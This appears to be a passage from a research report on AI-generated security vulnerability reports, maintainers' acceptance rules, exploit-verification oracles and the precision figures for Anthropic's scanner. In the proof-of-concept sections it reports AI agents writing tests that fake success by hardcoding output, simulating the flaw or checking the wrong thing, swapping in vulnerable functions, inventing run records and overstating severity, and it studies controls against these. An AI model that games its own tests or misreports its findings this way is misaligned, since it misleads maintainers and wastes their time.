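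In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the maintainers used the time to take holidays, review proposed features that had been waiting, fill gaps in the documentation and return to neglected parts of the code. Vulnerability reports had been crowding out the project's other work, including work that prevents future bugs.

Stenberg expected a backlog to arrive in August. According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, the first report arrived after half an hour, but only seven came in that week, and one of them was a real vulnerability of low severity. Seven a week is no more than the rate before the pause, so reporters do not seem to have saved up their findings. Stenberg thought it unlikely that attackers had taken advantage of the month-long pause, but said he did not know yet.

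### A serious flaw, and a move into the open

On 15 September 2026 Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a flaw in curl that the company's new OSS Scanner had helped to find. The flaw was a use-after-free, meaning that curl kept using memory after releasing it. If a user uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could break off the transfer so that its own data later landed in that memory, and curl could then run code from the server. The report included a Docker image, a packaged environment in which anyone could reproduce the attack.

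The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high severity, its first such rating since October 2023. It then cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six. The 14 October release fixed the flaw and 21 less serious vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Maintainers can evidently confirm a long, AI-assisted report quickly if it includes something they can run.

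Over the past few years, the curl team could quickly rate more than 90% of all submissions below high severity. Since 26 October 2026, curl has therefore asked reporters to file low- and medium-severity findings as public issues on GitHub, and it keeps only high and critical cases private on HackerOne. Outsiders can now help judge a claim, write the fix and check it. Researchers were already using AI tools to check every published fix for gaps and similar mistakes, and the maintainers prefer to get that scrutiny before a release.

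However, attackers can read the reports too, which gives them somewhat more time to use a flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg accepts this risk for flaws that are not terrible. He and his colleagues had considered dropping low-severity reports altogether, but reporters could still have obtained CVE records for genuine vulnerabilities by appealing.

Curl has instead raised its threshold for the low rating. AI tools increasingly report strange sequences of options that do something unexpected but that no real application would use, and the project now treats more of these as ordinary bugs. This makes confirmation rates from late 2026 hard to compare with earlier ones, including the rate for the 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl in a single email in November.

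### Bounty programmes and other projects

The Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded programme that had rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software since 2013, stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026. In their notice, its organisers wrote that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted (Internet Bug Bounty, 2026). Fabricated reports posed little threat to the programme, because it paid only after a project's maintainers had fixed a vulnerability and published an advisory. Finders had received 80% of each reward and projects 20%, a split that makes most sense when finding a flaw is harder than fixing it.

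Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, had paid researchers through this programme since 2016. It is a volunteer project without a budget for bounties, so its rewards ended too. The project still accepts and triages reports, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. OpenJS Foundation's *OpenJS Security Update Q2 2026* (2026) lists 352 reports over the preceding two years, or about 15 a month. In February 2026 reports rose to 4.6 times their earlier level, and in March there were 65.

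Curl received eight reports in February, so the two projects did not go through the same events at the same time. HackerOne data also showed that the flood had hit curl harder than similar projects, so curl's figures for 2025 are probably worse than typical. Its experience in 2026 seems more widely shared. Google stopped taking AI-generated submissions to the reward programme for its open-source software that same spring, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

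Duplicate reports are a particular problem for the Linux kernel. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. A duplicate can be completely accurate and still be worthless to the maintainers, who have to read it closely to see that they already know about the flaw.

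AI-written reports have made things harder for good researchers as well as maintainers. Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, complained that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. Help Net Security quotes him as saying he can't see himself continuing to send original research to programmes that can't tell him from someone with no credibility.

### Three sets of acceptance rules

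Several large recipients of security reports have written down what an AI-assisted report must contain before they will spend time on it. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, which the Chrome browser's security team wrote for its own staff, starts with warning signs: references to irrelevant CVE records, calls to functions that do not exist, or a claimed crash without a stack trace (the list of functions that were running when the program failed). Another sign is a proof of concept that modifies the browser to call an internal function directly, which an attacker could not do.

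Staff then skim the report for the bug and skip the prose. They check the references, look at the proof of concept without running it, and search the code to see whether the functions in the stack trace could have called one another. These checks are quick. If a report has neither a simple, plausible proof of concept nor a valid-looking stack trace, staff should not analyse it in detail and may close it. Using AI does not by itself make a report invalid, but staff may give an AI-written report lower priority than one that looks careful and human-written.

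In May 2026, the Linux kernel developers merged guidance by Willy Tarreau (2026, *Documentation*) for people who send reports. Reports should be short and in plain text, with the affected files, versions and impact at the top. Reporters must test a reproducer thoroughly, and should seriously doubt the finding if the reproducer fails or the tool can't produce one. They should also propose and test a fix.

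Tarreau asks reporters to describe a bug's impact with verifiable facts, such as "this bug permits any user to gain CAP_NET_ADMIN" (the privilege to change a machine's network settings), rather than list speculative consequences. Because these reports go to a public list, reporters should hold back the reproducer itself until a maintainer asks for it.

GitHub asks for the most evidence about impact. GitHub's *Raising the bar*, also from May 2026, requires a working proof of concept that demonstrates real exploitation and shows which security boundary an attacker can cross. GitHub considers a report incomplete if it only states what a flaw "could lead to" without showing it. GitHub also publishes a list of findings it will not accept and explains where it draws its boundary. For example, if an attack works only when the victim downloads and trusts a malicious project, GitHub generally regards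 that as the victim's decision, not a failure of its own controls.

| | Chrome | Linux kernel | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow the rules | Staff who triage reports | People who send reports | People who send reports |
| Evidence of the behaviour | A simple proof of concept that looks workable, or a valid-looking stack trace | A reproducer that the reporter has tested | A working proof of concept that the reporter has validated |
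| Evidence of impact | No trust in a prose account of how an attacker reaches the flaw | Verifiable facts, without speculation | Demonstrated exploitation across a security boundary |
| Fix | Not required | Proposed and tested | Not required |
| If the report falls short | Staff may close it without detailed analysis | Maintainers may ignore it | It counts as incomplete; findings on the excluded list can also lower the sender's reputation score |

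Chrome's test is the easiest to pass, and it decides only whether someone will look more closely. It would probably have stopped much of what curl received in 2025, because a code search shows in seconds that a function in a stack trace does not exist. It would have stopped much less in 2026, because the 43% of reports that described "just a bug" were right about the program's behaviour, and many could have included a working reproducer. The kernel's and GitHub's rules on impact address such reports, but they work only if the project publishes its security boundary, as curl does.

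The kernel project's requirement that reporters supply a fix moves some work from the maintainer to the reporter. At curl, this would save maintainers only the quicker part of the job. The requirement may help more as a test of whether the reporter understands the problem, since someone who has run the reproducer before and after a fix has at least seen the problem appear and disappear.

These standards predate the surge in AI-written reports. An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation, which had no section on AI, already listed a reproducer as absolutely necessary in a security report, and GitHub says that it has always expected validation. The main change is that recipients now enforce the standards more firmly and stop reading sooner.

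Some have also started to consider reporters' track records. Since 27 July 2026, newcomers to GitHub's public bounty programme have been able to send up to four reports before they must meet a threshold based on their record. GitHub's *Next chapter* sets the reward for a critical flaw at a fixed $10,000 in the public programme and at $30,000 or more in a new invitation-only one. Filtering by reputation takes little effort and might help people in Shah's position. But a reporter's reputation doesn't show whether a particular finding is true, and a newcomer who wastes four reports may find it hard to get a fifth one read.

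### Flaws that are hard to demonstrate

Some real vulnerabilities are hard to demonstrate. They may depend on the precise timing of two threads, on hardware the reporter does not own, or on a memory layout that varies between machines. Requiring a proof of concept therefore favours flaws that are easy to demonstrate, which are not always the most dangerous.

The serious curl flaw from September is a good test of the objection. To run code on the victim's machine, an attacker needs an upload of roughly 135 kilobytes, knowledge of the victim's processor type, and a sequence of memory allocations that varies between Linux distributions and between applications. The curl team expected most attempts to only crash the program. If the finder had achieved only a crash, the report would have met Chrome's standard and, with a reliable reproducer, probably the kernel's, but it would have failed a requirement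 for demonstrated exploitation like GitHub's, even though the flaw was just as dangerous.

The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, a fuller version of the kernel developers' guidance from later in 2026, states that an issue that cannot be reproduced is by definition not exploitable and therefore not a security bug. This is true if "cannot" means that nobody could ever reproduce it. In practice, a maintainer learns only that one reporter or model failed to reproduce it, and an attacker with more time might succeed.

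Their practical argument is stronger. Many unverified reports turn out to be invalid, and they take maintainers' time away from real flaws. Producing a reproducer used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work, but Stenberg now calls it "just a prompt or two". A missing reproducer therefore counts against a report more than it did a few years ago. Including one still proves less than it seems to, because a proof of concept can be faked.

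The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* describes a procedure in which an AI assistant tries to build a reproducer, writes a fix and tests it. If any of these steps fails, the assistant must say so explicitly in the report. So a reporter can still submit a flaw without a reproducer if the report makes clear that it is missing, although the maintainers warn that they may ignore such a report. *Security bugs* adds that they would rather triage a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability, and asks people who are unsure to report privately.

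That advice fits awkwardly with another rule in the same document. Reporters must treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug, often on the same day. Someone with an uncertain AI finding could reasonably read the document either way. The kernel developers reason that secrecy protects little when other people with the same tools already know about the flaw, but they still ask reporters not to publish the reproducer.

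It is hard to find out how many real flaws these rules exclude because, as with Elastic's filter, people rarely look again at a closed report. Curl's move to public reports partly addresses this. When the maintainers decide that a public report describes no vulnerability, they give it a label that anyone can see, and they will reassess it if someone objects with a convincing argument.

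## What does a working exploit prove?

A proof of concept is an experiment that tests a claim about a program. Someone runs it against the real program and uses an oracle, the automatic check described earlier, to determine whether the claimed problem occurred. Maintainers demand proofs of concept because the result should not depend on who wrote the report. But an agent that finds a flaw often writes the proof of concept too, and sometimes the oracle.

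Agents are poor judges of their own experiments. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as biased towards "success". A model asked for a working test tends to produce something that looks like one, even when the bug does not exist, and it may invent the record of a run. A bad test is worse than no test for anyone using these tests to sort true reports from false ones.

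### How an oracle decides

The simplest oracle is a memory-error detector such as AddressSanitizer. It works the same way whatever the bug report predicts, so a mistaken theory about the code does not affect the result. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contestant's system earned points for an input that triggered such a detector when the organisers ran the input on their own copy of the program.

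A detected memory error is good evidence that the behaviour is real, but much weaker evidence that an attacker can use it. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa et al., 2026) points out that the test may run with privileges an attacker would not have, and that some errors, such as reading a single byte too many, are hard to exploit on their own. Memory detectors also miss most flaws in web applications.

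Other oracles check what the attacker gained. Since November 2025, Apple has used one, called Target Flags, in its bug bounty. Each time a device starts, the operating system picks random values and stores them where any program can read them, so knowing them proves nothing. The researcher has to make the attacked program hold one of the values in a processor register, read or write at an address that one of them gives, or jump to that address as if it contained code. The program then crashes, and the crash log shows how much control the researcher had. The reward depends on that level of control.

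Apple requires the attacking program as well as the log, and the log alone would not be enough. Apple's instructions include a short sample program that crashes itself at the flagged address to show researchers what a good log looks like. The sample exploits nothing, yet its log has the flagged address in the right place, so an engineer has to notice that the process that crashed was the sample itself. Apple also warns that "Not every crash is exploitable", and its staff still judge whether each crash could plausibly matter in a real attack.

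Testers of web applications can plant a random string in a file that outsiders should not be able to read, and accept the proof only if the agent returns the string, which is practically impossible to guess. To test whether an attacker can change data, they can specify a new value and check whether it appears in a protected database row.

### Tests that succeed without the flaw

In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how often a test looks successful without reaching the flaw. They had agents using three models from 2025 write proof-of-concept tests for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, with up to ten attempts per run. A test passed if it finished without an error and printed an agreed success marker. In most runs the agent also received a suggested path through the code, and the test had to reach the end of that path. The researchers then compared the lines each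 passing test executed with the known location of the flaw.

Of 338 runs, 116 produced a passing test, but only 65 of those tests reached the flawed code. The other 51 (44%) were false successes. False successes were more common in runs without a suggested path, where 52 of 60 runs passed but only 22 reached the flaw. With a path, 64 of 278 passed and 43 reached it. The stricter check in the runs with a path probably helped, although the agents in those runs also had more information.

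Even 65 may be too high, because the final comparison checks only whether the test ran the flawed method. A harmless call to that method would count.

The researchers read the false successes by hand and sorted them into classes. To see how the classes differ, suppose a shared calendar should hide private appointments from other users, and an agent reports that guests can read them. A sound test would store a private appointment in the real calendar, log in as a guest, request the appointment, and report success only if its text came back.

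In a "hardcoded" failure, the agent writes the expected outcome into the test. For example, the test prints "Dentist, 3 pm" as what the guest saw, although those words were written in the test file and never came from the calendar.

In a "simulation", the agent rebuilds the flaw in its own code. For example, it writes a small calendar inside the test file, leaves out the permission check, and shows that a guest can read everything. The leak is real, but it is in the agent's own program, which nobody uses. In one of the Java cases, which concerned a library that unpacks archives, the agent demonstrated the flaw in an unpacking routine it had written itself.

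"Bad validation" means the success check is unrelated to the flaw. The test sends the guest's request to the real calendar, which refuses it, but the test reports success because the server replied. One of the Java tests looked for evidence of the attack, then printed a second success message whether or not it found any.

Gezgin and colleagues also found tests that used a feature as intended, which is like logging in as the appointment's owner to read the appointment. In other tests, the agent tried one promisingly named function after another. Some of these problems arose because the agent had received a vague description of the flaw or a path through the wrong part of the program.

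A maintainer who runs any of these tests will see the success message, so "I ran it and it worked" is weak evidence until someone has read what the test does.

### Keeping the oracle out of the agent's reach

*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and the oracle on separate machines. The agent has the source code of a web application and can send requests to a copy running on the oracle's machine. That machine also runs programs that wait for connections. The network blocks the agent from contacting these programs directly, so any connection they receive must have come from the application. The agent submits evidence, such as the contents of a planted file, and the oracle reports only whether it matches.

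The researchers also tested the agents without the oracle on a collection of small Python web programs. Of the exploits that their full system classed as successful, 42% were real, compared with 19% for a simpler agent with the same tools. They give the precision with the oracle as 100% "by construction", meaning that it follows from the design rather than from a count of checked results.

Oke and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle is "mechanism blind". It confirms that the attacker got the file but does not identify which flaw made this possible. They therefore also check that the successful request matches the flaw when they test a known one, but accept any real exploit when an agent searches freely.

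The researchers then tested Ulysses on 25 real web applications with published vulnerabilities. When told the kind of flaw and the affected component, it proved the flaw in 10 of the 25. Without that information it proved 4, and with a list of warnings from the scanner Semgrep it proved 3. Finding the flaw seems to have been harder than proving it. Each figure comes from a single run per application, so the difference between 3 and 4 could be due to chance.

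Antiproof applies planted secrets to a wider range of software, including databases and operating systems. It has one small oracle for each thing an attacker might gain. To check for a login bypass, for example, it places a relay in front of the protected pages, and the relay gives out a secret if a request gets through without a valid login. A language model sets up a realistic installation of the target, and people review it and the oracle. They can then reuse both for many findings, which takes much less time than reviewing each one separately.

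Antiproof scanned 50 widely used open-source projects, starting with 17,574 suspicious places in the code. It produced a test that set off a crash check for 1,212 of them, and a proof that an attacker gained something for 510. The share of crashes that led to such a proof varied widely between projects. In the operating system FreeBSD, 3 of the 180 candidates that set off the crash check led to a proof, compared with 32 of 34 in the web server Tomcat. Some programs may be harder to exploit, or the agent may be worse at attacking them.

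The oracles accepted 510 proofs, but the researchers had time to select only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure. They had received 12 CVE records when they wrote the paper, so it is unknown how many of the 510 proofs maintainers would accept.

### When a model writes the oracle

A planted secret works well for stolen files and bypassed logins, but many flaws need their own check. This is common in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money according to fixed rules. *SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to design the check. The model writes a test for the reported flaw and picks a value that the attack should change, such as the contract's recorded owner. The system reads that value before and after the attack, and a model then judges whether the change fits the report.

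Two security experts reviewed SmartPoC's results on two collections of vulnerable contracts. In the first, 117 of its 119 confirmations were correct (98.32% precision), and in the second, 365 of 370 were correct (98.65%). It confirmed about 85% of the flaws in each collection.

Every contract in those collections had a labelled vulnerability, which left few opportunities for a false confirmation. The researchers therefore also repaired 239 contracts and gave SmartPoC the original reports, which were now false. SmartPoC still produced a test that ran to the end in 121 cases. The before-and-after comparison rejected all but two of these tests, a false-positive rate below 1% across the 239 contracts.

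Real scanner warnings were harder to judge. Chen and colleagues ran six analysers on the two collections and on 114 recently published Ethereum projects, and experts checked samples of the warnings that SmartPoC had confirmed. Its precision was 76% and 80% on the collections and 75% on the recent projects. By extrapolation from the samples, SmartPoC wrongly confirmed roughly 16% of the false warnings on the recent projects. Reports of newly repaired flaws are evidently much easier to reject than the false alarms scanners normally produce.

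One cause was the wording of the warnings. For an analyser that writes very short warnings, 14 of the 20 wrong confirmations arose because the model misread the warning. A check based on a misreading can run correctly but test for the wrong thing. People can review Antiproof's oracles once and reuse them, but SmartPoC creates a new check for each finding, so a reviewer would have to read every one.

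### Controls

Careful procedure can prevent or expose most of these failures. The easiest control to arrange is a clean environment. Someone other than the agent that wrote the test runs it on a fresh installation, with no files left from earlier attempts. Otherwise, a success check that looks for a certain file may find one that the agent created in an earlier attempt.

AnyPoC has a separate checker that reruns each finished test and examines the evidence. The whole system produced 37% more valid tests for real bugs than general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and rejected 9.7 times more false reports. It found 121 new bugs from more than 2,000 candidate reports on twelve large programs, and developers confirmed 108 of them. The checker is also a language model and can make mistakes, but it takes no part in trying to make the test succeed.

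The target must also be the unmodified official program at a stated version. Chen and colleagues saw models "cheat" by replacing a contract's function with a vulnerable one inside the test. SmartPoC removes any functions in the test that have the same names as the target's. The oracle needs similar protection, because a pass proves very little if the agent can edit the success check or the planted secret. Keeping these on a separate machine from the agent is safer than telling it to leave the files alone.

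Running the test on a repaired version is often the most informative control. If the calendar's developers fixed the permission check, the hardcoded test, the simulation and the test that accepts any reply would still report success, because none of them depended on the flaw. An exploit that worked through some other flaw would also still succeed, so the same run would expose it. A new finding has no official fix yet, so the reporter has to write one, as the Linux kernel developers already ask reporters to do. The fix must leave the program's normal functions working, because switching off the calendar would stop the leak whether or not the permission check caused it.

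Flaws that depend on timing need repeated runs. If a test succeeds with probability p in each independent run, the chance that all n runs fail is:

chance of n failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an exploit works 5% of the time, 20 runs will all fail about 36% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. A report on such a flaw should therefore state the success rate and the test conditions, for example "11 crashes in 200 runs on a four-core machine". The repaired version needs as many runs. With a 5% success rate, one run without a crash would be almost no evidence that the fix worked, whereas 59 would be fairly good evidence.

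A flaw can be dangerous even if attempts to exploit it rarely succeed. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts.

### What no run can settle

The photo resizer from the first section would pass all these controls, since its crash is real and disappears once the developers check the length of each line. But the overflow isn't a vulnerability, because anyone who can supply the settings file can already run commands.

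An oracle that checks for an attacker's gain comes closer to proving a vulnerability, but someone has to decide who counts as an attacker. Antiproof uses a language model to infer this from the project's documentation. Shakevsky and colleagues accept that their system may report exploits that a project doesn't try to defend against. They also note that maintainers sometimes dismiss a flaw as out of scope while real attackers are using it. Rerunning the exploit will not settle whether such a flaw is in scope.

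Failed attempts are even harder to interpret. AnyPoC's output is the same whether a report is false or the agent could not build a test for a real bug. The result can also depend heavily on luck, as it did for rConfig, one of the applications in the Ulysses tests. Without hints, the agent found the flawed code but noticed a protective component used elsewhere in the program, and never established that the flaw was reachable. When it started from Semgrep's warnings, it built a working proof for the same flaw.

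How much a failure should count depends on how often the system succeeds with real flaws. If p is the probability that the report was true before the attempt and r is the share of real flaws the system can prove, then, assuming it never confirms a false report:

probability after a failure = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p))

Suppose a report has a 50% chance of being true, and a system tries and fails to prove the flaw. If the system can prove 85% of real flaws, about SmartPoC's rate on its benchmarks, the failure lowers the probability to 13%. At 40%, the rate for Ulysses with some information about the flaw, the probability falls only to about 38%. At 16%, the rate for Ulysses without that information, it falls to 46%, so the failure is almost no evidence against the report. These rates come from different kinds of software and would not transfer directly to a new target.

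Sometimes an attempt to exploit a reported vulnerability fails because the benchmark's accepted answer is wrong. When Chen and colleagues investigated SmartPoC's failures, they found at least 14 mistakes in their benchmarks. One mistake was listing a contract as vulnerable through a branch of code that could never run.

### When the evidence is a mathematical proof

Researchers can test some claims about cryptography by running an attack. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The attack takes a few hours, and anyone with the code can check that it recovers keys. Other attacks would take longer than the age of the universe, so nobody can demonstrate them. The evidence for those attacks has to be a proof that they would work and a calculation of how long they would take.

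Software can check such a proof. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a core program, the kernel, verifies that each step follows from the rules. Readers then don't have to trust the author, human or AI, about the steps. But the check doesn't establish that the formal theorem means the same thing as the one in the paper. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers with AI-written Lean versions, warns that people must still verify this match. A valid proof of a slightly different theorem is like a security test that rebuilds the flaw in the agent's own code.

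According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), AI-written Lean code is valuable evidence, but readers should run some tests before relying on it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically. Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, can also have bugs, and its developers had to fix one in its logic earlier that year.

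On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with formal proofs in Lean. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to resist future quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the results. One paper describes a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. Anthropic also published a list of places where the formal proofs differ from the papers. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) links to this list and warns that a correct formal proof may not match every published claim.

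The attack works on structured lattices and exploits the extra regularity that makes encryption with them faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored that regularity. If the number of structured components stays fixed and each has size n, the number of steps in the new attack grows as n to the power of some constant times log n. The result was alarming because this growth is far slower than cryptographers had expected.

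The formula does not specify the constant, so the theorem would be true whether it is 1 or 16. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256, and the base-2 logarithm of 256 is 8. With a constant of 1, the attack would need about 256⁸ steps, or 2⁶⁴, which is enormous but not impossible for ordinary computers. With a constant of 16, it would need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps.

Experts therefore had to work out what the result meant for the standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had access to the findings from 16 November and published its assessment on the day the papers came out. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need much less computation and are already far out of reach. The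 panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs, so this part of the assessment relies on AI work that has no formal proof.

The panel also pointed out that the theorem proves a speed-up as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add more components to reach a higher security level. The panel expects the attack to improve soon, but whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards is an open question.

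The practical advice differed slightly. The panel recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support and continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Ryan told people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys or settings is more likely to expose data than the attack is. Neither recommendation follows from the proof alone. Outsiders could at least examine this proof. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have separate cryptographic findings that they have not made public.

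Anthropic also reported that it had failed to find a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, or a better attack with ordinary computers on either kind of lattice. The panel counted this, along with the new supporting theorems, as meaningful evidence that the mainstream unstructured systems are secure. It asked AI companies to publish which attacks they tried, which systems resisted them, and how much effort the companies put in. Outsiders need those details to judge how thorough a search was.

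## Why do accuracy figures for AI findings differ so much?

Accuracy figures for findings by Anthropic's models differed widely in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. The same month, the company's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and the curl team accepted five (11.1%).

The dashboard figure mainly measures whether reported problems are real, while curl's measures whether they are vulnerabilities under curl's own rules. The figures therefore differ in meaning, even though both look like precision, the share of reported findings that are true. They also cover different findings, judged by different people.

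### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The dashboard of 2 November covers a year of searching open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude produced a candidate | 37,966 |
| An outside firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm judged it valid | 6,009 |
| A maintainer received a report after the firm's review | 1,862 |
| A maintainer received a report directly from Anthropic | 3,225 |
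| Maintainers received a report by either route | 5,087 |
| The maintainer responded | 3,635 |
| The maintainer released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage, so a candidate may be little more than a suspicion. Six outside firms reviewed 17% of the candidates, trying to reproduce each problem, decide whether it was real and rate its severity. They judged 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be valid, or 94.2%.

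Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings straight to maintainers, so the reported findings are not a subset of the 6,009 valid ones. Fewer than a third of the valid findings had led to a report. Anthropic explains that it and the firms lack the capacity to report everything they confirm, and some of the unreported findings are probably duplicates.

Anthropic counts a finding as valid if a firm judged it to be a real vulnerability, even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A maintainer might not fix a bug that falls outside the project's threat model (the attacks it tries to prevent), for example, or that sits in code attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic includes these findings because the firms give their verdict before the maintainer has seen the report. Because they are included, the 94.2% is strong evidence for only the first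 of the five claims in a vulnerability report, that the behaviour is real.

Anthropic calls the true positive rate only one proxy for the programme's impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though it lags. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, or 12%, but this share is not an accuracy rate either, because a maintainer may fix an ordinary bug or take months to fix a real vulnerability. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

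### What became of curl's 45 vulnerabilities

*Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes OSS Scanner as a free service that uses Mythos and other Claude models to scan open-source projects and send maintainers reports with proposed fixes. Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, applied to join at the end of October. The 45 claims arrived in an automated email early on 5 November, three days after the dashboard snapshot. The scanner had rated one medium and 44 low. Each came with a reproducer, and many with a suggested patch.

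Stenberg reports that the team had judged all 45 by 18 November. Five (11.1%) were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one claim was wrong. The vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs together make 41 real defects, or 91% of the 45, which is close to the dashboard's 94.2%. The 36 ordinary bugs account for nearly all of the gap between 94.2% and 11.1%. Some of them would probably have counted as valid on the dashboard, since a bug outside a project's threat model can still count there.

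The scanner did much better than curl's other reporters at describing real defects. About 43% of all reports over the year were judged "just a bug", and in April another 15–16% were vulnerabilities. Of the scanner's reports, 80% were judged just bugs and 11% were vulnerabilities. It was evidently no better than other reporters at recognising which defects matter for security. In slides from October, Stenberg had described AI as "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context".

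The 11.1% is itself imprecise, because five successes in 45 are consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 5% to 24%. Curl had recently raised its threshold for the low rating, and 44 of the 45 claims were rated low, so the batch was bound to do badly. A year earlier, the team would probably have counted more than five of the same claims as vulnerabilities. The figure also leaves out 23 bugs that the scanner listed separately from its vulnerability claims, which the team had not yet analysed.

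Counting too early would have given yet another figure. On 9 November, vulnerability-data vendor VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) noted that curl had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Anyone who assumed the other 15 were vulnerabilities would have put the scanner's precision at 44%, four times the final figure.

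### Which findings the firms see

The firms reviewed 6,376 findings, but there is no evidence that they chose them at random. If they had, a sample this large would almost certainly put the true rate for all candidates within one percentage point of 94.2%. Reviewing more findings chosen in the same way would not correct any bias in the selection.

By May, most of the reviewed findings were ones that Mythos had rated as severe. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for securing important software, Mythos had rated 6,202 of 23,019 candidates (27%) high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these. The firms had reviewed only about 1,900 findings of any severity, so roughly nine in ten reviewed findings came from that 27%. Anthropic openly prioritises findings that look severe, which is sensible if the aim is to fix dangerous flaws quickly, but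 this makes the reviewed findings a poor sample of the rest.

Echo, a software supply chain company, objected that the reviewed findings behind the May figure of 90.8% were unlikely to be a random sample, so the rate might mainly reflect the quality of the best candidates (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*).

By November, 31,590 candidates had not been through a firm's review. The precision of the full set could therefore range from 16%, if none of them were valid, to 99%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but the dashboard doesn't provide enough evidence to narrow the range much. In May, Anthropic projected that its existing candidates would yield nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. It applied the rate for the 1,752 reviewed candidates to all 6,202, which works only if the unreviewed ones prove to be high or critical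 vulnerabilities at the same rate.

The true positive rate has risen since May. If Anthropic has not revised the earlier counts, the firms reviewed 4,476 findings between the two snapshots and judged 95.7% of them valid. Better models or a different choice of findings to review could explain the rise. VulnCheck asks whether the treatment of duplicates and withdrawn findings contributed.

Accuracy figures also depend on who judges the findings. Anthropic engaged the six firms and acknowledges that they sometimes misjudge whether a finding is valid. Maintainers know more about how people use their software, but they are judging their own code, so when they disagree with a firm, neither is automatically right.

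Precision also leaves out every flaw that a tool misses. On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos found nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026) writes in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that Aisle, whose product had found bugs in curl the year before, then ran its system and sent 29 reports, six of which led to CVE records. This is the vendor's own account, but it quotes Stenberg's public posts. Three weeks after the empty result, a researcher at Anthropic reported the serious upload flaw that curl fixed in October.

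### Severity

A finding still counts as valid on the dashboard even if a firm lowers its severity rating from critical to low. In the May update, reviewers judged 1,587 of the 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical to be valid (90.6%), but only 1,094 to be high or critical (62.4%). Someone deciding how urgently to work on a fix would need the second figure.

Maintainers lowered the ratings further. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. These percentages don't directly show how many of Claude's high or critical ratings held, but they imply that maintainers also rated between 47% and 56% of those findings high or critical.

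Echo examined 27 findings that had received CVE records. Claude had rated eight of them critical, but only one of those eight was still critical after maintainers and independent scorers had rated them. Claude had overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 findings and understated that of one.

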